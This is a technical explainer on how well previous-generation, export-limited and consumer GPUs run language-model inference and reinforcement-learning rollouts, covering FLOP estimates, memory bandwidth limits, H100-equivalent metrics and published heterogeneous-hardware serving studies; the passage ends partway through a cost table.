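# Running AI inference on older or lower-grade hardware and its effect on compute estimates

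## How is AI compute measured, and which chips count as older or lower-grade?

AI compute is the computing work needed to build and run artificial-intelligence models, or the stock of chips that can do it. Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform very many simple calculations at once. Training produces the model, and for the largest models it uses thousands of the fastest chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, such as the answer to a question. It can often be done on a data-centre chip two generations old, or on one that its maker slowed down to satisfy US export rules. How far such chips can replace new ones affects forecasts of how much AI the world can run. It also matters for the export rules and for laws that apply to models based on the compute used to train them.

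A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Large models have tens of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Most estimates of compute start from the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

### Amounts of work and rates of work

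Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is a number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An estimate that confuses the two will be wrong, and the usual notation makes them easy to confuse. On its page for the H100 chip, NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, defines FLOPS as floating-point operations per second, but writes the unit as both "teraFLOPS" and "teraFLOPs" in a single table. Many research papers use FLOPs as the plural of FLOP, meaning an amount of work.

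Two approximations convert parameter and token counts into FLOP. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, made up of the same 2N to pass the token forward through the model and roughly 4N to work backwards and find how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, uses the same two coefficients in its formulas for chip utilisation and text generation.

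Both approximations leave out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text, so the formulas underestimate the total for very long documents. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so N counts only those, although the whole model still has to fit in memory.

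Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as about 45 billion such answers. In general, inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, since 2N × 3D = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

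Dividing work by rate gives time. The H100, NVIDIA's flagship chip of 2022, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. No real training run sustains that peak, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a target of more than 40% of it. At 40%, one H100 would need about 500 years to train the example model, and 10,000 of them would need 18 days. The 1,000-token answer requires a seventh of a second of arithmetic on one chip at its peak. In practice a single user waits much longer, because the chip has to do more than arithmetic.

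### Four properties of a chip

Chip makers advertise operation rate, measured in FLOP/s, and most compute estimates use it. Three other properties determine how well a chip runs a finished model.

Memory capacity limits how large a model a chip can hold. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the example model takes up 140 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so the model needs at least two of them. The later H200 has 141 GB, which fits the parameters but leaves almost no room for the KV cache (the stored intermediate results for the text so far), which a working system also needs.

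Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its processors. To write one token for one user, the chip must read every parameter the token passes through. An H200 moves 4.8 terabytes (TB) per second, so reading 140 GB takes 29 milliseconds and the 1,000-token answer takes at least 29 seconds. This limit applies to decode, the phase in which the model writes one token after another. In prefill, when the model reads the prompt in parallel, operation rate usually matters more.

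When a model is too big for one chip, the chips running it must exchange intermediate results at every step, so the speed of the links between them matters. NVIDIA's link, NVLink, carried 300 GB per second on the V100 of 2017, 600 on the A100, 900 on the H100 and 1,800 on the later Blackwell generation. Cards without NVLink communicate through the computer's general-purpose PCI Express slot, which carries 128 GB per second in its fifth generation.

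All four interact with number precision. A chip can store and multiply numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each halving cuts memory use and traffic by about half and, on a chip with the right circuits, roughly doubles the operation rate, but it makes rounding coarser. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two 8-bit floating-point formats that trade range against precision. NVIDIA's 4-bit format limits the rounding error by giving every block of 16 values a shared 8-bit scale. The scale brings storage to 4.5 bits per value, which is why NVIDIA claims a saving of up to about 3.5 times over 16-bit storage instead of 4. NVIDIA says the loss of accuracy compared with 8-bit is often less than about 1%.

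Older chips lack circuits for the newer number formats. The V100 has no listed 8-bit rate for its matrix units, the A100 handles 8-bit integers but not 8-bit floating-point numbers, and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic arrived on NVIDIA's data-centre chips only with Blackwell. A chip can still store numbers in a format it cannot calculate in, which reduces the handicap. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a deployment on H20 chips, which have no 4-bit circuits. Much of the model is stored in memory at 4 bits, while the data passing through it use 8. This saves memory and bandwidth but does not speed up the arithmetic.

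### The specifications, and how to misread them

Since the A100, NVIDIA's chips have been able to skip half the multiplications in a model if two of every four parameters are zero. This doubles the chip's peak speed. Makers call the doubled peak the sparse rate and the ordinary peak the dense rate. Few large language models have zeros in this pattern, so the dense rate is the relevant one. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), for example, lists a dense peak of 835 trillion FLOP/s and a sparse peak of 1,671 trillion FLOP/s for its test chip, but does not use the sparse mode.

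NVIDIA's data sheets are inconsistent about dense and sparse rates. The A100 sheet lists both (NVIDIA, 2021), but the H100 sheet lists only the sparse rates, marked with an asterisk. Using the H100's headline 16-bit figure of 1,979 in the training example above would give nine days instead of 18. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* mistakenly lists the H100's dense TF32 rate, 495, as its dense 16-bit rate. It therefore puts the H100's 16-bit speed at 3.3 times the H20's, when the correct ratio is 6.7.

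The rates below are dense peaks in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Launch | 8-bit rate | 16-bit rate | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | none listed | 125 | 16 or 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 624 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2024 | 296 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
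| B200 | 2024 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| RTX 5090 (consumer) | 2025 | 419 | 210 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s |

The V100 row uses figures from an NVIDIA data sheet (2019), and the H200 row uses NVIDIA's product page. The operation rates for the B200 and B300 are one-eighth of NVIDIA's figures for its eight-chip servers, then halved to exclude the speedup from sparsity. The H20's operation rates come instead from LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a report on running a large model on these chips, and its memory figures come from Tom's Hardware. Most launch dates are the dates of the first shipments recorded by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress.

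Figures for the same chip can vary by product. The H100 in the table is the standard server module; the H100 NVL, a plug-in card, is about 16% slower in arithmetic but has 94 GB of memory and 3.9 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Blackwell chips run about 10% faster in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks than in eight-chip servers, which is why the B200's 8-bit figure is sometimes given as 5,000. Some of the installed memory is also unusable. The data sheet from NVIDIA (2026) lists 1,440 GB for an eight-chip B200 server, or 180 GB per chip, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 268 GB of usable memory for the B300. The B300's 8-bit figure applies only to floating-point numbers. NVIDIA removed nearly all of that chip's 8-bit integer capacity, so software written to use integers on an A100 will not run correspondingly fast on a B300.

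### Previous-generation, export-grade and consumer chips

A previous-generation data-centre chip is one that was once its maker's best product but has since been surpassed. The V100 and A100 clearly qualify. The H100 and H200, known together as the Hopper generation, now qualify too. According to Epoch AI's sales record, the newer Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of NVIDIA's data-centre compute revenue by spring 2025, about two and a half years after the first H100 shipped. Blackwell is itself close to being surpassed, since NVIDIA describes its successor, Rubin, as ramping into full production. NVIDIA lists each Rubin chip at a preliminary 17,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, with 22 TB per second of memory bandwidth.

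Between the A100 and the B200, the 16-bit operation rate rose about sevenfold, but memory bandwidth rose only fourfold. The performance gap between the two chips is therefore smaller for work limited by memory bandwidth than the difference in their 16-bit rates.

NVIDIA makes export-grade chips from current designs and disables or limits whatever US rules restrict at the time. It designed the A800 and H800 of 2022 to comply with a rule that focused on the links between chips. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA cut NVLink to 400 GB per second on the A800 and 450 on the H800, and otherwise kept both close to the originals. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) lists the A800 and H800 with the same operation rates and memory bandwidths as the A100 and H100. In October 2023 the US government restricted these chips too by limiting total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operation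 rate multiplied by the bit length of the operation. NVIDIA then made the H20 to comply with the new limit, and it reached customers in February 2024. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's operation rate, but it has the same 900 GB per second of NVLink, 20% more memory and 19% more memory bandwidth.

Consumer chips are graphics cards for gaming PCs. They use ordinary graphics memory instead of the stacked high-bandwidth memory of data-centre chips, and have much less of it. In a white paper on its RTX cards, NVIDIA lists 24 GB for the RTX 3090 and 4090 and 32 GB for the RTX 5090. When a chip multiplies two grids of numbers, it adds up long series of products and can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. The 5090 works half as fast with the more precise 32-bit total, which is the basis of its row in the table. With 16-bit totals, it reaches 838 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers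 and 419 trillion on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* instead lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", a sparse 4-bit figure that is 16 times the dense 16-bit rate in the table. The card has twice the memory bandwidth of a V100 and nearly as much as an A100, but it has no NVLink, which makes it poorly suited to models that need many chips.

### H100-equivalents

To add up a mixed collection of chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for instance, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate instead.

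By this measure, an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and a B200 as about 2.3. The V100 counts as only 0.06 because the substitution compares its 16-bit rate with the H100's 8-bit rate; at 16 bits on both sides, it would score 0.13. The unit is practical because makers publish operation rates for nearly every chip, and a single number makes different firms' hardware comparable. But it is based only on operation rate, so it leaves out memory, bandwidth and links. It also leaves out 4-bit arithmetic, so the B300 and B200 have the same H100e even though the B300 is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits.

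Operation rate alone can miss large differences in inference speed, as the H200 shows. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it with the same operation rate, manufacturing process and power draw as the H100, so it counts as 1 H100e. Yet in NVIDIA's own comparison it runs Llama 2 70B up to 1.9 times as fast, largely because its extra memory lets one chip serve 32 requests at once instead of 8. That figure is a projection under conditions NVIDIA chose, and the advantage may well be smaller in other settings, but it cannot come from operation rate, which is the same for both chips.

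For the H20 the error is larger. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a study of how to configure model-serving systems, points out that the export cut to the chip's compute left its memory bandwidth untouched, so work limited by memory is barely slowed. One can express this in a second unit, the bandwidth-equivalent, which is a chip's memory bandwidth divided by the H100's. A million H20s equal 150,000 H100e but 1.2 million bandwidth-equivalents, an eightfold difference that depends entirely on which specification the analyst uses.

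## Does running a model need the same hardware as training it?

The speed of training a large model depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while the speed of writing an answer depends mostly on how fast its memory is. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, such as the H20, is therefore a poor choice for training but can be a good one for inference. How well it suits inference depends on how many users share the chip and how much of its work is reading prompts rather than writing answers.

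### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference starts with prefill, in which the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, layer by layer. It fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt, so one slow fetch supports hundreds or thousands of fast calculations. In each layer, the model also computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens need for attention. The chip stores these in the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

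Decode produces the remaining tokens. The chip passes the newest token through every layer, compares it with the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, and produces the next token. Then it adds the new key and value to the cache and starts again. These steps cannot run in parallel because each one needs the token from the previous step. Without a cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

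Processing a 1,000-token prompt (prefill) and generating a 1,000-token answer (decode) take about the same number of operations, since both take roughly 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. But decode moves far more data from memory. For a model with 30 billion parameters stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each, prefill reads the 30 GB of parameters once, while decode reads them about 1,000 times, for a total of about 30 TB.

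Operators cut this traffic by batching requests, so that one read of the parameters serves many users. Batching doesn't reduce the traffic from reading the KV cache, because every request has its own cache. For Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model, How To Scale Your Model calculates a cache of 6.7 GB for one text of 8,192 tokens. The caches for four such texts take up more memory than the model, which needs 26 GB at 16 bits. Later models have much smaller caches, because several parts of the attention step share the same keys and values.

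### The time per token

In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) derives the time per token for the simplest case, in which one chip runs a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) on short texts. The chip performs two tasks in each decode step.

It must read the parameters. If each takes up p bytes and the memory bandwidth is W bytes per second, this takes pN ÷ W seconds. It must also do the arithmetic. With b requests in the batch and an operation rate of C, this takes 2Nb ÷ C seconds. A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower job determines the total:

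time per token = max(pN ÷ W, 2Nb ÷ C)

The reading time does not depend on b, so adding requests to a small batch takes no extra time, as the chip's arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle. This holds until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at a batch size of pC ÷ 2W. The number of parameters cancels out, so this threshold depends only on the chip and the number precision. Above it, each extra request makes all the others take longer, and total output stops rising.

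For the 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the reading time is 30 GB divided by the chip's bandwidth, so each token takes at least about 15 milliseconds on an A100, 9 on an H100 and 7.5 on an H20. The threshold is 624 ÷ (2 × 2.0), or 156 requests, on the A100, compared with 295 on the H100 and only 37 on the H20. The technical essay *How fast can an LLM go?* also gives 295, using figures that match a pair of H100s.

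The table shows the formula's results at four batch sizes. Each cell gives the time per token for one user, then the chip's total output.

| Batch size | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 ms, 67 tokens/s | 9 ms, 112 tokens/s | 7.5 ms, 133 tokens/s |
| 32 | 15 ms, 2,100 tokens/s | 9 ms, 3,600 tokens/s | 7.5 ms, 4,300 tokens/s |
| 64 | 15 ms, 4,300 tokens/s | 9 ms, 7,100 tokens/s | 13 ms, 4,900 tokens/s |
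| 256 | 25 ms, 10,400 tokens/s | 9 ms, 28,600 tokens/s | 52 ms, 4,900 tokens/s |

The H100 performs 8-bit operations 3.2 times as fast as the A100, but it is only 1.7 times as fast in decode until the A100's batch reaches 156 requests. The H20 is the fastest of the three at small batch sizes. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 requests and the A100 overtakes it at about 74. At 256 requests, the H20 produces less than a fifth of the H100's output. The H20 therefore suits a service that has light traffic or promises each user a fast answer. An operator with hundreds of simultaneous requests for one model gets far more output from an H100.

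The A100's threshold of 156 applies if the software calculates with 8-bit integers. If it stores parameters at 8 bits but calculates at 16 bits, the threshold halves to 78.

Measurements on real chips show the same pattern. *Hetis* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2025) ran a small model on an A100 and on an RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020, and found the A100 2.45 times as fast in prefill but only 1.47 times as fast in decode. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated an H100 running a 176-billion-parameter model and changed one property of the chip at a time. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill only 17% slower. Removing nearly a fifth of the processor cores made decode about 2% slower, and removing half made it 22% slower.

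The formula does not predict that last figure. Zhang and colleagues used a batch of 64, and an H100 with half its arithmetic capacity should not reach its threshold until a batch of about 148, so the formula predicts no slowdown. Real systems shift gradually from one limit to the other, partly because, as How To Scale Your Model explains, software rarely overlaps reading and calculating perfectly. The formula is therefore likely to overestimate the performance of chips with very little arithmetic capacity, such as the H20.

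Batch size also determines the tradeoff between the speed of each copy of a model and total output. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) estimates that 1,000 hypothetical inference chips could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but reduces total output by a factor of about 15. Dean calls total memory bandwidth the most direct measure of inference performance, which is true for decode below the threshold but not for prefill or very large batches.

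### Long texts

The thresholds above ignore the KV cache, and with long texts this matters a great deal. During decode the chip reads each number in the cache, does about one multiplication and one addition with it, and moves on. A larger batch cannot improve this ratio because it brings more caches with it. How To Scale Your Model therefore treats decode attention as always limited by bandwidth, and adds its reading time to the formula as a separate term:

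time per token = (b × cache size) ÷ W + max(pN ÷ W, 2Nb ÷ C)

The textbook's exercise uses a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with 100 kilobytes of cache per token, so a text of 8,192 tokens needs 0.82 GB of cache. An A100 or H100 has 50 GB left after loading the parameters, enough for about 60 such texts. Both chips therefore run out of memory well before they reach their thresholds of 156 and 295. At 60 texts, the formula gives about 1,500 tokens per second for the A100 and 2,500 for both the H100 and the H20. With short texts, the H20 is well behind the H100 at that batch size, but here its faster memory makes up for its slower arithmetic.

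More memory does not always solve the problem. How To Scale Your Model finds that going from 16 simultaneous requests to 240 would take 12 times the memory and raise total output by only 22%, for Llama 2 13B running on eight of Google's TPU chips with 8,192-token texts. At 240 requests, nearly all the memory traffic comes from the cache, so batching saves almost nothing.

Long prompts have the opposite effect, since they mean more prefill. Prefill processes the prompt's tokens together, like a batch, so arithmetic becomes the limit once the prompt is longer than the threshold. On an H20 the threshold is 37 tokens, or a couple of sentences. Reading 8,000 tokens takes 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 8,000, or 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. At peak rates this takes 0.24 seconds on an H100, 0.77 on an A100 and 1.6 on an H20.

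Whether an older or slower chip is competitive can depend entirely on the mix of prefill and decode. The next table compares two requests that each total 8,500 tokens, again for the 30-billion-parameter model with 60 requests in the decode batch. Each cell gives the chip time one request uses, which is all of its prefill plus a sixtieth of each decode step. The figures leave out the arithmetic for attention and assume chips reach their peak rates.

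| Request | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token prompt, 500-token answer | 1.1 s | 0.44 s | 1.8 s |
| 500-token prompt, 8,000-token answer | 3.9 s | 2.3 s | 2.6 s |

The H20 does a quarter as much work as the H100 when summarising documents, and the A100 easily outperforms the H20 on this task. When a model reasons at length about a short question, the H20 comes within about 15% of the H100. Any single figure for the H20's inference performance therefore depends on an assumed mix of such tasks.

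Operators can reduce the burden of long prompts in two ways. When many requests begin with the same text, the chip can keep the cache for that text and skip that part of prefill. Operators can also run prefill on one set of chips and decode on another, sending the cache from the first to the second. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Splitwise, that runs prefill on H100s and decode on A100s to save money and power. This arrangement still needs some new chips and a network that can move nearly a gigabyte per long request.

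### Models that need several chips

Many current models, including the previous section's 70-billion-parameter example at 16 bits, do not fit on one chip. The usual solution is to divide every layer among several chips, which is called tensor parallelism. Eight chips together read the parameters eight times as fast as one, but they have to stop several times in each layer to combine their partial results.

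Erdil adds this waiting time to the formula. He assumes four exchanges per layer and one microsecond for a message between neighbouring chips, which is close to the best NVIDIA's software can do. For an 80-layer model on eight chips, the waiting time is about 1.2 milliseconds per token. Reading the parameters takes another 8.8 milliseconds on eight A100s and 5.2 on eight H100s. Because the waiting time is the same for both, the H100s' speed advantage falls from 1.7 times to about 1.55.

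The effect grows as operators add chips to make answers faster. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the same work, concludes that a dense model's maximum writing speed rises only with the cube root of the chips' memory bandwidth. An H100's bandwidth advantage over the A100 would then make the model only about 20% faster. This estimate holds only if the older chips have equally fast links. In a group of RTX 5090s, which lack NVLink, delays in communication between cards can outweigh the benefit of their good memory bandwidth.

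Mixture-of-experts models suit chips with fast memory and slow arithmetic, but they also usually need fast links between chips. Each token uses only a few of the model's experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, but the tokens in a large batch together use nearly all of them. The chips must then read the whole model while doing only a fraction of the arithmetic. If each token uses a tenth of the parameters, the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck rises tenfold, to about 370 requests on an H20 and nearly 3,000 on an H100. Fast links are needed because the experts usually sit on different chips, so every layer has to send each token to the right chips and collect the results.

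Mixing chip types inside one copy of a model is harder still. *Coral* (Mei, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a system for running models on assorted cloud chips, uses tensor parallelism and expert parallelism only among identical chips in the same machine, because both methods run at the pace of the slowest chip. Across machines, one can hold the first layers and another the rest, with more layers going to the faster machine, or each can run a full copy and take as many requests as it can handle.

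### What training needs instead

Training processes very large numbers of tokens at once, so the chips use each parameter thousands of times each time they read it from memory. The batch is far above the threshold on any chip, so the speed of training depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. The example run in the previous section took 10,000 H100s 18 days. Finishing in the same time at the same utilisation would take about 32,000 A100s or 67,000 H20s. This is possible, but it would take a great deal of power and space, and all those chips would have to work in step.

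Training also needs much more memory than inference. A common training method stores each parameter as a 16-bit working copy and a 32-bit master copy, which together take six bytes. The gradient, which records how the parameter should change, takes another two. The optimizer, the procedure that applies the changes, keeps two 32-bit running averages for each parameter, which take eight. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one for 8-bit inference. The 30-billion-parameter model therefore needs 480 GB for training, or six 80 GB chips, while a single chip has more than enough memory to run it.

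Training must also store activations, the intermediate results it needs to work backwards through the model. How To Scale Your Model estimates that training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 40 GB for parameters, 100 GB for the optimizer and 2.5 TB for activations. During inference, the chip can discard activations almost at once.

The largest difference is in communication. A training run spreads copies of the model over many groups of chips, and each copy processes its own share of the data. After every step, all the copies must combine their gradients before any can continue. For the 30-billion-parameter model, each copy contributes 60 GB of gradients at 16 bits. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *StreamRL* that ordinary training involves so much of this all-to-all traffic that it is difficult to spread across data centres. Separate copies of a finished model don't need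 to exchange anything, so they can run in different buildings or countries, and a failure in one affects only its own users.

Adding old chips can slow a training run down, because every copy of the model waits for the slowest one. Suppose an operator with 1,000 H100s adds 1,000 A100s and gives every chip an equal share of the data. The H100s spend most of their time waiting, and the whole group runs like 2,000 A100s, which is 37% slower than the H100s alone. Giving the A100s smaller shares would fix much of this but complicate the software. The problem hardly arises in inference, because the A100s can run their own copies and add to the total output.

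### Reinforcement learning is partly inference

Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, which combines inference with parameter updates. The model generates many answers to problems such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. A checker scores the answers, and a training step adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then generates the next round. Generating answers is ordinary inference, with the same prefill, decode and KV cache, and it can run on different chips from the training step. *ReFlow* (2026) describes separate hardware for the two stages as increasingly common.

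Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case of this separation in *INTELLECT-2*. Their company, Prime Intellect, trained a model with 32 billion parameters while volunteers around the world used whatever hardware they had to generate the answers for training. A trusted central cluster did the training steps. After each step, relay servers sent the 62 GB of new parameters to the volunteers, which took 14 minutes on average. Each round needed 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems.

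Volunteers with slow chips or connections could not keep up with the newest version of the model, so the central training cluster accepted answers from versions two or more steps old. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scores rose just as fast with delays of up to four steps as with none. If training required answers from the newest version, the cluster would have to stop and wait for the slowest volunteer, and the scheme would fail.

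The team also had to catch volunteers who cheated, for example by running a smaller or more coarsely rounded model. Each volunteer submitted a compact record of the model's internal results along with the answers. A validator then ran each finished answer through the correct model and compared the internal results with the volunteer's record. Because the whole answer already exists, checking it requires only prefill, not decode, and can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

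The engineering worked well. In the main run, the volunteers took about 29 minutes after each broadcast to produce enough verified answers, and the central cluster took about 21 minutes per training step, so the two overlapped almost completely. The model improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, its starting point, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. It rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming benchmark, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. It also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the aims.

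Jaghouar and colleagues say that volunteers can use consumer cards, but a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so a volunteer would need several cards working together. The faster contributors had full machines of H100s. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates chips of very different speeds, but weaker evidence that old or cheap chips can do most of the computation.

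It also reports that reinforcement learning used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute to generate answers as to train on them. That ratio is surprisingly high, since training takes about 6N operations per token and generation only 2N. If it counts operations actually performed, the volunteers' machines must have generated at least 12 tokens for every token the cluster trained on. Some of that excess is plausible, because the team discarded every problem on which all 16 answers got the same score. But the ratio may instead count the capacity of the chips involved, much of which sits idle during decode.

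The share varies by task. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed a model learning to fix software on 32 H800s. Writing answers took 54% of each round, training took 23%, and starting up the test environments took much of the rest.

Gao and colleagues, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems, where the model writes long answers in a few turns, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game with up to 100 turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time. Every turn adds new text for the model to read, so tasks like this are mostly prefill. The H20s' advantage in mathematics was smaller than their specifications suggest. Six H20s have 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of two H800s, which would cut the time to 28%. As developers train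 more models to act as agents over many turns, more of the work will run best on chips with fast arithmetic. Gao and colleagues' system sends each type of task to the chips that suit it, and they have used it for a week-long training run on more than 3,000 chips.

Moving only the text generation to cheaper chips saves a moderate amount. Zhong and colleagues generated text on 32 H20s in one data centre and trained on H800s in another. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave 1.23 to 1.31 times as much output per unit of hardware cost as using H800s for everything. Sending the updated parameters between the sites took less than 2% of the time, even for a model ten times as large.

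Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, extended the idea to two Chinese chips, Huawei's A910X and Iluvatar's BI-V150. The A910X has almost the same 16-bit operation rate and memory bandwidth as an A100. At the paper's hourly costs, the A910X, BI-V150 and H800 offer similar arithmetic per dollar, but the A910X offers 1.7 times and the BI-V150 2.2 times the H800's memory bandwidth per dollar.

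The CadenceRL system starts answers on any chip and moves them as they grow. Long answers tend to end up on H800s, where fast memory helps most, while the cheaper chips handle large batches of short ones. Compared with the best existing scheduler on the same mixed chips, CadenceRL raised total output by up to 48% and cut the time for the slowest answers by up to 64%. Those gains come from better scheduling and do not show that a mixed group beats one made up only of H800s. A group of 16 A910Xs and 16 BI-V150s, with no H800s, generated the most tokens per dollar of any mixture tested, though the training steps ran on H800s in every experiment.

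## How well do older and lower-grade chips run current models?

In published tests, the better chip's advantage ranges from 16% more output to 20 times as many tokens per dollar. The gap is small for decode on models of up to about 70 billion parameters and large for mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters that have to answer each user quickly.

### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

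*HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares four A100s with four Tenstorrent p150a cards running Llama 3.1 70B. Each group handled 32 requests at a time, with 512-token prompts and 128-token answers. The p150a is a new card with ordinary graphics memory, and it costs $1,400, compared with about $7,000 for a used 80 GB A100. The A100s were 2.52 times as fast in prefill but only 1.16 times as fast in decode.

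Number precision probably accounts for some of that narrowing. The model takes up 148 GB at 16 bits, but four p150a cards have only 128 GB of memory, so they must store part of it at lower precision. This also reduces the number of bytes they read per token. Park and colleagues kept the default mix of precisions in Tenstorrent's software, and summary quality scores rose or fell by about 3% or less.

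Results like these are the reason to split a request between two kinds of chip. A router sends the prompt to a prefill server, and a decode server then fetches the KV cache over the network. Each server needs its own full copy of the model.

Chips from different makers also arrange the cache differently in memory. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) flattens the cache into one long row of numbers before sending it, then rebuilds it in the receiver's layout. If the two servers divide the model among different numbers of chips, the receiver must also merge or split the pieces of the cache. This system copies the cache through each server's ordinary memory on the way. HAWK instead rearranges the cache on the prefill GPU, where memory bandwidth is largely idle, and sends it straight into the memory of the decode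 cards.

The transfer takes longer for longer prompts. For Llama 3.1 70B, 64 tokens produce 20 MB of cache, so a prompt of about 8,000 tokens produces 2.5 GB. Park and colleagues' timings imply that HAWK moves this in about 0.44 seconds over a 200-gigabit network, within 0.4% of the time it takes between two groups of A100s. The same transfer through ordinary server memory takes about 11 seconds. The delay occurs once per request, before the second token, and with HAWK it is well under a tenth of a second for a typical chatbot prompt of 800 tokens. Splitting therefore adds little delay if the network is fast and the software can send data directly between the chips, but is close to useless otherwise.

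To test the full system, Park and colleagues used four A100s for prefill and compared A100s with p150as for decode. They raised the request rate until one request in ten missed its time limits. At that point, the system with p150as produced 0.5% less output than the all-A100 system on chatbot requests and 7.9% less on summaries, but about twice as much per dollar spent on chips. Its output per watt was 15% to 26% higher, based on power for the processors only, not memory.

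Replacing the p150as with H100s raised output by only about 7%, probably because the prefill chips were the bottleneck and left the H100s mostly idle. The system with H100s produced 96 tokens per second. Even four A100s can read the 148 GB model about 50 times per second, which would give more than 1,500 tokens per second for a batch of 32. The small gain therefore doesn't show that a $1,400 p150a is nearly equal to an H100.

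### How much of the saving comes from the hardware?

Many reports of savings from mixed chips compare new software on mixed hardware with older software on uniform hardware. *Cost-Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference via Cross-Tier GPU Heterogeneity* (Yu, 2026) provides enough data to separate the effect of the software from that of the hardware. Yu's system, HeteroServe, runs models that take images as input. Consumer RTX 4090s convert each image into a form the language model can read, and A100s do both prefill and decode. The cards therefore exchange only about 4.5 MB per image. Splitting prefill from decode would mean sending 350 MB of cache for the same request.

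The table shows Yu's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that describes images, generating answers of up to 128 tokens. The baseline is vLLM 0.3.0, an early-2024 version of a widely used program for serving models.

| Chips | Software | Hardware cost | Tokens/s | Tokens/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A100s | vLLM 0.3.0 | $64,000 | 3,886 | 60.7 |
| 4 A100s | HeteroServe | $64,000 | 5,986 | 93.5 |
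| 2 RTX 4090s and 2 A100s | HeteroServe | $38,000 | 3,156 | 83.1 |

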